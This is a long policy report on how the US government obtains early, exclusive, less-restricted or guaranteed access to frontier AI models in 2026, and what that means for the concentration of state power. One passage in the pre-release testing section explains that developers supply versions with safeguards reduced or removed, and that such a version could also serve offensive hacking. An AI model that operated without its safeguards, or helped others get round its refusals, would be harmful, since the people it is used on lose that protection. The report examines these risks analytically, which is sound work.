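# Government preferential access to frontier AI models and the concentration of state power

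## What governments and AI developers exchange

Government preferential access to frontier AI means that a state tests or uses the most capable AI models on better terms than other users. In return, the state usually offers the developer benefits such as money, contracts, legal protection or help guarding its data centres. Governments have long bought technology on special terms, but AI developers sell much the same general-purpose product to banks, hospitals, students and intelligence agencies, so a privilege for one customer can disadvantage the others.

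### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A contract to supply a ministry with "frontier models" for five years therefore covers systems that nobody has built yet, and neither party knows what they will be able to do.

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares advanced AI models with sensors, lasers and avionics, which already fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen states. The comparison is imperfect because a user can switch a model from one purpose to another by typing a different request. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief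 break in.

A government has preferential access when it can use a model earlier, more fully, more securely or on looser terms than other users can. Many government purchases don't meet this definition. For example, OpenAI has a statewide agreement under which California's public agencies pay no monthly platform fee and get a 50% discount on usage, according to its *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*. This isn't preferential access because the agencies are getting a lower price on a product that companies also buy.

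### Four kinds of preferential access

Early access means that the state gets a model before others do. For example, under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), developers may voluntarily give federal agencies certain models up to 30 days before other outside partners receive them.

In the strictest form of exclusive access, the state is the model's only user. In a looser form, the model goes only to users the state approves. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

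A third kind is access to a modified or less restricted version. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and put filters around them, and a government may want fewer refusals, or a model adapted to its own work. Accenture Federal Services (2026), a contractor to US agencies, announced that it and the developer Reflection were customising models for the government. One national security customer is to run Reflection's models on air-gapped infrastructure, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks. (This comes from a press release, and describes work still under way.)

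Finally, guaranteed capacity is a promise that the model and the computers it runs on will be available when the state wants them. In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. He also orders a plan to give those agencies enough advanced computing.

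These kinds of access often overlap. A 30-day preview is exclusive while it lasts, and the vendor cannot easily switch off a customised model that runs on the state's own machines. It still makes sense to name each kind separately in an agreement, because they affect other people differently. Early access makes other users wait, and exclusive access denies them the model. Guaranteed capacity affects them only when computers run short. A less restricted version may not affect other customers at all, but it removes a safeguard that might have protected the people on whom the state uses the model.

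### Testing a model and using it

Evaluation access lets a government test what a model can do and how it fails, while operational access lets it use the model for its own work. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, was to receive evaluation access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models for government work through a version of ChatGPT that already had federal security authorisation. This was operational access, but little about it was preferential.

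Evaluators can get much more access to a company's systems than ordinary users need, such as civil servants who draft letters with a model. When OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators, it offered them model checkpoints (copies saved at stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A government that obtained the same materials for testing would have most of what it needed to run the model itself.

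This is one reason evaluation access can turn into operational access. Another is that evaluators test whether a model can break into computer systems by having it try. A test on a replica produces a score, but a successful test on software in real use reveals an exploitable flaw, which an agency can report to the manufacturer or keep for its own operations.

The institutions also overlap. The National Security Agency both protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, and under the executive order its director decides which models the scheme covers. The relevant clause provides for "access" without restricting it to testing, and leaves limits on use to a separate framework. The White House finalised that framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

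None of this shows that an agency has used a test copy operationally. Some overlap between testing and operational use is also desirable, because a government that discovers a dangerous flaw during a test ought to get it fixed. The wording of the arrangement keeps the two separate. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks whether access under the order covers only the capability under review, whether it ends on a set date, and whether the developer can revoke it. These are good questions for any evaluation agreement, because if the answers are no, the agency effectively has operational access.

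### The exchange and its remedies

The state gives developers money and contracts, but much of what it offers isn't financial. In the June memorandum, the White House tells agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint security exercises and better protection of data centres. The state also offers political backing. Data centres have met local opposition over electricity demand and utility costs, and the president has repeated his support for building them quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Hurel argues in the RUSI commentary that being known to give the US government early access may also give a developer an advantage in later procurement.

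In return, the state receives some mix of the four kinds of access. The memorandum's stated aim is to give national security staff the most advanced models from several vendors "without delay". The state also learns about upcoming models and, in some arrangements, gets a say in who else may use the model.

The third part is what each side can do if the other breaks the deal, and their options are far from equal. A government can end a contract. The White House memorandum directs agencies to do so, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The directive also covers companies that work only as subcontractors, and agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. A government can also act outside the contract, for instance by designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from specified federal systems or contracts.

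A developer can decline to renew, keep its next model out of a voluntary scheme, or sue. Suing is difficult because both the order and the memorandum include the standard statement that they create no rights enforceable against the government. If an agency used a test copy for a forbidden purpose, the developer would need to base its suit on a contract or a statute.

If a government breaks the terms of its contract, the developer's quickest remedy is to cut off the service, which it can do as long as the model runs on its own servers. A clause guaranteeing capacity removes that option. Governments want the guarantee because no commander wants a supplier to be able to stop a system in the middle of an operation. But a developer that agrees to such a clause gives up its main means of enforcing the others, and should settle what will replace it before signing.

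### Why each side needs the other

AI developers need compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which they train and run models, and electricity to power it. They also need legal permission. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, and the company cut off every customer to comply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model, where earlier controls had covered chips or copies of the model itself. Developers have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a government that can stop their sales with a letter.

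The fourth need is security. Foreign intelligence services may try to steal a model, and rivals may attempt distillation, which means training a copy on the model's answers to a large number of questions. A private company can defend itself against some of this, but it cannot collect intelligence on foreign spies or run government background checks on its staff.

States need a capability that few organisations can produce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that there are perhaps four frontier projects, and warns that if costs keep climbing towards hundreds of billions of dollars, cost alone will restrict frontier training to very few organisations. The US government does not build frontier models. Its centre for testing them, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), gets $10 million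 a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In the June memorandum, the president tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which suggests that some officials had worse tools at work than at home.

How long this scarcity will last is uncertain. Hurel observes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have come much closer to closed models in capability. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that in July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, though one benchmark is weak evidence. If capable models did become common, the bargain would shift in the state's favour, because a state would have less reason to offer developers much in return for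 privileged access, while developers would need electricity and permits as much as before.

### A more capable state and a more concentrated one

State power becomes more concentrated when effective power shifts to fewer officials and legislatures, courts, subordinates, rival parties and the public are less able to check them. A state can become more capable without any such shift. OpenAI says that linguists in Minnesota's government draft translations with ChatGPT and review the drafts themselves, which has cut work that took weeks to under two days. Residents get information sooner, and no one is less able to object to government decisions.

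Checks on state power can also weaken without the government gaining any new capability. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and the administration recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted by ABC News. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Either way, the public has lost a source of information about frontier models.

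The hard cases combine a gain in efficiency with the loss of people who could stop or expose a decision. Suppose an agency needs 500 analysts to monitor a protest movement, but only ten if it uses a frontier model. The agency becomes more efficient, but it no longer depends on 490 people who might have refused, resigned or gone to a newspaper. Measuring efficiency would not reveal that loss. It is more useful to list who could have stopped or exposed a decision before the arrangement and who still could afterward.

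Whether developers should be among the checks on government is open to dispute. The White House memorandum bases its case for strong access on a chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders. On this view, a company that blocks a lawful operation is the unaccountable party, which is a reasonable point because nobody elected its executives. But the argument depends on the other checks working well. The memorandum forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and all of them answer to the president. A state can have both strong capability and outside checks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), for example, proposes publicly owned AI infrastructure alongside expiry dates on AI decision-making authority and independent oversight bodies with subpoena power.

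### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

In early December 2026, the United States relies on formally voluntary arrangements, and six companies have agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic has won one court case and lost another over its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It is seeking a rehearing. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Lawmakers have promised oversight on subjects that include AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

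Because so much is unsettled, the same six questions are worth asking about every arrangement, whether it is a contract, an executive order or an informal understanding.

1. What does the state give? The answer should include favours without a price, such as security help or support for a new data centre.

2. What access does it obtain? A good answer names the kind of access, the version of the model and the end date. Hurel points out that "trusted partner" and "preview access" do not describe levels of access at all.

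3. For which uses? Testing, office work and military operations call for different limits, and the agreement should make clear what an agency must do before it moves from one to another.

4. Who else is admitted, and who chooses them? A White House official told CNBC that participation in the American scheme is voluntary and that the government does not approve releases. Two people familiar with the matter told the same broadcaster that developers' partner lists now need government approval, as The Next Web relays.

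5. Who can refuse or leave, and at what cost? *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes control over frontier AI as spread among several partly independent centres, each with a lever of its own. A right to leave is worth little to a company that would lose unrelated business by using it.

6. Who outside the executive can see the arrangement? When agency heads make exceptions under the June memorandum, they must report them to two presidential advisers, and the memorandum contains no matching duty to tell Congress. Large companies have read the rules for reviewing frontier models while the public has not, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting on the commercial frontier models that the Pentagon uses, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains. Secrecy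 need not be total even where it is justified: *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of decisions in which officials may classify what a record contains, but not the fact that it exists.

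## What the state gives: money, contracts and protection

A benefit gives the government leverage over an AI developer only if the developer would suffer without it and officials could take it away from that developer in particular. A permit that a single agency can delay therefore gives officials much more leverage than a tax break that every business receives. Contracts are probably now among the smaller benefits for the largest developers, though they attract most of the attention.

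### Defence awards and one-dollar deals

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) to help the armed forces use advanced AI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that each company received a contract worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon didn't specify the missions, and the agreements covering classified networks came later.

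The $200 million is a maximum, which a company earns only if the Pentagon orders that much work. Officials can therefore pressure a company by ordering less, without cancelling its contract.

The xAI award also shows that a developer may have more at stake than its AI contract. Earlier that summer, President Trump had fallen out with Musk and threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, including those other than xAI. The Pentagon instead gave Musk more federal work.

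Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for the rest of the federal government, announced that agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each, according to Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*. Like California's discount, this gave the government a low price rather than preferential access. It was hardly a subsidy to the developers, but it brought them many government users and a better chance of selling to those agencies later at a normal price.

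Edwards argues that these deals give the companies leverage over the government. Agencies that build their routines around a tool come to rely on its supplier, including when the tool fails or someone breaches the supplier's systems. This is a reasonable worry, though she offers it as a forecast. Having two suppliers helps only if agencies keep their records and procedures in a form that either company's model can use.

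### The $46 billion request

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was far larger. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $58.5 billion for AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link the military services' information and command systems. Of that, $46 billion was for what the summary calls a "sovereign AI arsenal". Press accounts often give the full $58.5 billion as the defence request for AI.

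The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirms the $46 billion, which it lists as "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure". The department also requested $2.4 billion for a largely classified item called AI-enabled deterrence and $500 million for demonstration projects, bringing the total for the three lines with AI in their names to $48.9 billion. The sovereign infrastructure item was new, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found a procurement line under that name with no funding in the two previous years.

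The money would pay mainly for computing. The department complains that it buys clusters of AI chips piecemeal and wants shared, government-owned infrastructure instead. The plan includes regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, small containerised units for the field, and some facilities that contractors would own and operate. Presumably, much of the money would therefore go to chipmakers and builders, not to the companies that make models.

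Owning its own machines would still give the state leverage over those companies, because it would depend less on them. But it would still need the developers to supply the model and its successors.

Congress had not provided the money by late November 2026. The administration had put the whole $46 billion into a separate $350 billion package, which it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation. This procedure lets the Senate approve certain spending by simple majority, so the Republicans would have needed no Democratic votes. The plan ran into trouble within the president's own party:

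- In June, the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, both senior members of the committee that writes spending bills, doubted that such a package would pass, according to Insinna (2026), in *'Not an option'*.
- House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports.
- In November, the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its regular spending bill. Golden Dome missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones were among the programmes that benefited.
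- The same month, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*.

Days later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said reconciliation was dead. Neither chamber had passed a regular defence spending bill, and the department was running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, according to a Breaking Defense report on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

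How Congress provides the money affects oversight as well as the total. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators argue that modernisation depends on steady funding and that "one-time infusions of cash" will not achieve it alone. They were mostly concerned with weapons, but annual funding also lets Congress ask each year what models the Pentagon runs on its computers and attach conditions, while a single large payment gives it only one chance to do so.

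### Relief from state law

In early 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" in which companies would give the federal government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for relief from state-level regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already proposed that year.

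The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a reworked US AI Safety Institute, the body that later became CAISI. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about the risks of their models and about "cutting-edge capabilities that support US national interests". It would also set up testing facilities on secure federal premises.

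Participating companies would receive liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this would require an act of Congress. Its example of a state regulation was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The companies would also get classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to government contracts, and protection for the information they share.

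Insurance Journal (2025) fairly summarised the offer as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models, but the offer leaves unclear how much state law the relief would cover and what "access" means. OpenAI first mentions all 781 bills, which covered many subjects, and then describes a narrower exemption from rules on frontier model security. The government would need evaluation access to learn about risks, but an interest in useful capabilities could easily lead to operational access.

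The more burdensome state rules became, the less voluntary the partnership would be, because a company that declined to join would have to obey rules that its participating rivals were exempt from.

The leverage that pre-emption gives the government depends on how Congress writes the statute. If it overrides state AI laws for every developer, the executive cannot withdraw the benefit from a company that displeases it. If it protects only participants, and an agency decides who counts as one, that agency gains considerable power over them. Either way, the White House can promise to support pre-emption, but it needs Congress to enact it.

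Pre-emption would also have a downside for the public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a commentary, observed that pre-emption could eliminate the pending state bills instantly. Developers would benefit from no longer facing dozens of conflicting rules. However, unless Congress replaced the bills, the federal government would be the only regulator of frontier models while also being a privileged user of them. AT&T's protection from antitrust law is one precedent for this kind of protection.

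### Land, power, credit and export permission

Developers asked for a lot of help with infrastructure. OpenAI complained in the same submission that transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. It proposed special zones with faster permits and exemptions from federal environmental review, and wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers prioritise turbines and transformers for data centres. Anthropic wanted a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, according to Just Security. By October 2025, OpenAI had welcomed an Energy Department move to streamline processes that delay energy projects.

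A permit applies to one site and usually one company, so it is a much more selective benefit than a general change in the law. An agency can also delay an application without refusing it, which leaves the applicant with little to challenge in court. But state, local and tribal authorities make their own decisions about land and transmission, so a developer on good terms with federal officials may still fail to get its data centre built.

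OpenAI asked the government for loans, loan guarantees and "offtake", a commitment to buy computing capacity before it is built. In a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The lender then charges less interest, and the government pays nothing unless the project fails.

The Department of War already has a lending arm, the Office of Strategic Capital. In its budget overview, the department requested $20 billion to cover the cost to taxpayers of loans the office would make under an existing $200 billion lending authority. The money is for industrial capacity and critical technologies in general, and the department doesn't mention AI developers as borrowers.

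Loans give the government leverage mainly when the borrower needs better terms. In 2025 the Energy Department agreed to defer loan payments by the mining company Lithium Americas and received warrants to buy 5% of the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. If an AI developer borrowed from the government to build a data centre and fell behind on payments, the government might ask for access to its models, among other things, in exchange for easier terms.

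Export policy determines which foreign customers a developer can serve and where it can build. In 2025 OpenAI proposed that Washington keep a three-tier system for AI exports but admit more countries to the top tier and remove limits on how much computing power they could import. China would remain in the lowest tier. A generous rule like this helps all American developers about equally, but officials can also direct an order at a single company, as the Commerce Secretary did with Anthropic in June 2026. Permission to export is probably the form of protection that officials can withdraw fastest and target most precisely.

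### Ownership stakes

In August 2025 President Trump called for the chief executive of chipmaker Intel to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company. He said he had suggested the stake to the chief executive, who had agreed to it. CBS News reported that the Commerce Department would provide up to $8.9 billion. The government received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

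The size of the government's stake in a company is a poor guide to the power it brings. A shareholder with 10% and no board seat has little formal control. The government has more control over US Steel, where its "golden share" lets it veto some corporate decisions.

By late 2026 the administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Its analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that Congress had not approved this strategy, whereas it did authorise the 2008 bank rescues.

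Politicians and executives discussed similar stakes in AI developers throughout the second half of 2026. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

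In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about such a plan. When TIME later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might".

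Officials disagreed about whether the government should own part of the AI companies. Asked in September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. In November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. By early December there had been no report of a completed federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

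The government paid Intel, whereas under Altman's plan a developer would give the government a 5% stake. CoinGape reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make 5% of the company worth $70 billion, or 350 times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract. A company is unlikely to give that much away without expecting something in return. The plan's stated purpose was to let Americans share in the gains from AI, but a government that owned 5% of a developer would also profit when its regulators treated the company gently.

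DeHaven objects that a referee should not have a stake in one of the teams. Democratic lawmakers have raised a related concern, that no safeguard stops the government's holdings from influencing its permit decisions. In frontier AI, the conflict of interest would extend to safety testing, because a government that evaluates a model before release could lower the value of its own shares by reporting a dangerous flaw. If all the leading developers gave the government the same percentage stake, as Altman proposed, it would have less reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to favour them all over newcomers and to put their value ahead of caution.

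### Is permission worth more than contract money?

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough measure of how much a defence contract matters to a large developer. At the end of 2025, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion, so a $200 million contract was equal to about 2% of it. By the end of July 2026, annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report that relied on one unnamed source, which would make the same contract equal to about 0.3%.

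The comparison is crude. It sets the ceiling of a whole contract against one year's sales, which exaggerates the contract's importance if the work lasts longer than a year. But it also leaves out sales to other agencies, sales through contractors, and sales to commercial customers who do defence work and might drop a supplier that the Pentagon had rejected.

None of these corrections seems large enough to reverse the result. Anthropic's government business would have to reach $6.5 billion a year to equal 10% of the July revenue rate. By contrast, an order that stopped all its sales would put about $178 million of revenue at risk each day.

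So for Anthropic, permission to operate matters far more than the 2025 contract. The conclusion probably holds for other developers with large commercial sales, but there are three qualifications:

- **Contracts and permissions overlap.** OpenAI said in 2025 that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, and that clearance to handle classified work could take a year or more. A defence contract can give a company a reason to obtain these permissions and a sponsor inside the government.
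- **Defence spending could grow.** If Congress funded the $46 billion request and one developer won a tenth of it in a single year, the $4.6 billion would equal about 7% of Anthropic's July revenue rate. That would be enough to make a company's managers think twice about a dispute, though still much less than they would lose if they could not sell at all.
- **Smaller developers are in a different position.** For a company with sales of $50 million a year, a $200 million contract is worth four years of revenue, and losing it could put the company out of business. The same company may have few foreign customers and no plans for a large data centre, so export rules and power permits matter less to it.

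Anyone scrutinising an arrangement should therefore redo the calculation for the particular company and include everything the government could withhold. For xAI, that includes anything it could withhold from Musk's other businesses.

### Public support and entrenchment

One good argument for public support is security. A developer pays the whole cost of protecting a model from foreign spies, but much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country, so without support it will probably spend too little. The government can also fund work that no commercial customer would buy. OpenAI's examples were models for classified nuclear tasks and for analysing satellite and map data.

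Another argument is that support for AI also benefits others. A new transmission line can serve homes and factories as well as data centres. OpenAI also proposed that the government digitise its paper records, which would help developers of every size as well as historians and other researchers.

Supporters also emphasise speed. OpenAI warned that China could gather money, energy and data quickly and that America's lead was narrowing. OpenAI stood to gain from the policies it recommended, so its account of the race with China needs independent confirmation, but the delays it described are a problem even if there is no race.

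Critics reply that the help goes to companies that are already dominant. The outlet Hard Reset, introducing an interview with Sarah West of the AI Now Institute think tank, argues that the government's exclusive procurement and land deals with the biggest AI firms keep power among a few players. The introduction doesn't measure how much of the industry's concentration comes from these deals rather than from the cost of training frontier models, which would keep most competitors out anyway.

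OpenAI's own proposals show how established developers could become entrenched without anyone intending it. The company suggested a fast track for federal security approval of AI tools. Possible criteria included having a model in the top 20 on a recognised test and the status of the company's clearance for classified work, which established developers could meet more easily than start-ups. But in the same document, OpenAI proposed a protected testing environment for start-ups and pointed out that the cost of data centres is hardest on newcomers.

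The arguments from security and wider benefits support programmes that any qualified developer can join, but give no reason to prefer a private deal with a named company. Speed is harder to dismiss as a reason for private deals, because officials can negotiate with four firms faster than they can run an open competition. If officials choose private deals, they can at least set an end date and start admitting other companies before then. Otherwise, a temporary arrangement gives the chosen firms a lasting advantage, especially where newcomers need a clearance that takes a year to get.

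## Government access before a model is released

The US government gets its earliest access to frontier models by testing them. Developers first agreed to such tests in 2024, with the Commerce Department. Since June 2026, an executive order has offered developers another route, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the main decision. The government has not published anything that settles whether agencies on that route may use a model or only test it.

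### From two developers to five

The Commerce Department's testing centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre was then called the US AI Safety Institute and had been created by the Biden administration. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

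Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. That depends on whether Meta counts as one, because the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models in late June (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Testing still takes place before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

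Testers have a good reason to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If an ordinary model refuses to write code for breaking into a computer, the tester learns that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have written the code. Testers need to measure that ability because a criminal who steals the model or gets around its refusals could use it. The same version would also be useful to an agency that wanted to break into computers itself.

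NIST says that evaluators from across government, not just the Commerce Department, may help test these models. It also says that a group of experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. It lists a clearer government understanding of "the state of international AI competition" as a benefit, which goes well beyond checking whether a product is safe. NIST did not announce when evaluators must give up their access, or what other agencies may do with what they learn.

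### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is strong at finding flaws in software, and offered it first to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. By early May the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models. President Trump declined to sign an early draft of an order, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

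Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme for "covered frontier models". The first step is a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Whether the scheme covers a model therefore depends only on its ability at hacking and related work. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it, although CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks.

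The NSA director then decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department has a consulting role in the scheme as a whole but isn't listed for this decision, and the order never mentions CAISI. The wording is also ambiguous, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model passes it.

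Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no published threshold to consult. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a company should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. She points out that export-control rules have done something like this for decades. The government publishes simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, but keeps its methods of assessment secret.

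Such a rule is harder to write for AI. The amount of computing used in training is easy to publish and measure, but De Mooy herself notes that later adjustments can change what a model does without much more computing. A detailed list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, but it might reveal to adversaries what American agencies can detect. Publishing the broad categories and keeping the test questions secret seems a reasonable compromise.

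The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get the model before its general release. The 30 days are counted back from that release, not from the public release as news reports often say, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in a restricted preview in the summer of 2026. If the government had used its full 30 days before a preview of that length, it would have had the model about 44 days before the public did.

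The order also leaves the timing vague. The period is capped at 30 days, but it is counted back from a company's planned release date, which can change. De Mooy observes that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. She proposes letting the developer release the model at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

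Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the developer's secrets, and a company has good reason to insist on them because a leaked copy of an unreleased model could cost it far more than a government contract is worth. But nondisclosure rules can restrict what evaluators tell people outside the executive branch, so a developer and an agency could both be satisfied with terms that left Congress uninformed.

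Finally, the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited reassurance. Just Security explains that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer also covers only section 3, and ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers against Anthropic.

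Critics from different political camps conclude that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Two weeks after that action, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the press then reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. *What Should Be Done*, by a former Trump White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, agrees that licensing now exists in practice and adds that not even the administration seems to know what a company must do to get approval.

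These critics are right that a company may feel unable to refuse a request it can legally refuse. But this pressure is a separate problem from the order, because developers would remain exposed to a sudden export-control letter even if Congress published every detail of the testing scheme. Both critics accept that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and the think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, subject to court review.

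### Why 30 days?

The draft that the president declined to sign set the access period at 90 days. According to an analysis quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the length of that period was the only major difference between the leaked text and the final order. Some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days.

The change from 90 days to 30 seems commercially significant. A developer that expects a new model to bring in $10 million a day would lose, or have to wait for, $600 million in sales over the extra 60 days. The analyst who called the change a very small concession was mainly worried about the review system, which is much the same whether a review takes two weeks or three months. Once the agencies have a classified test and a list of covered models, a later president can easily lengthen the period.

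A longer period of government access before release can improve safety, because evaluators need time to learn how a model behaves and the developer needs time to fix the problems they find. If evaluators report a serious flaw on day 13 of a 14-day review, the developer must fix it in one day or delay the release.

### Does access stop at testing?

The clause on access doesn't limit it to testing, and other parts of the order point in both directions.

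In section 2, the president tells officials to make cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models", available to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals. He also orders a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Both involve using AI for defence, so the order as a whole covers more than evaluation. However, neither provision explicitly allows an agency to start this work during the 30-day preview.

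The list of requirements that access must meet includes the word "use". Officials could have relied on it to write a rule that limits a preview copy to testing, or equally one that permits defensive work or anything lawful.

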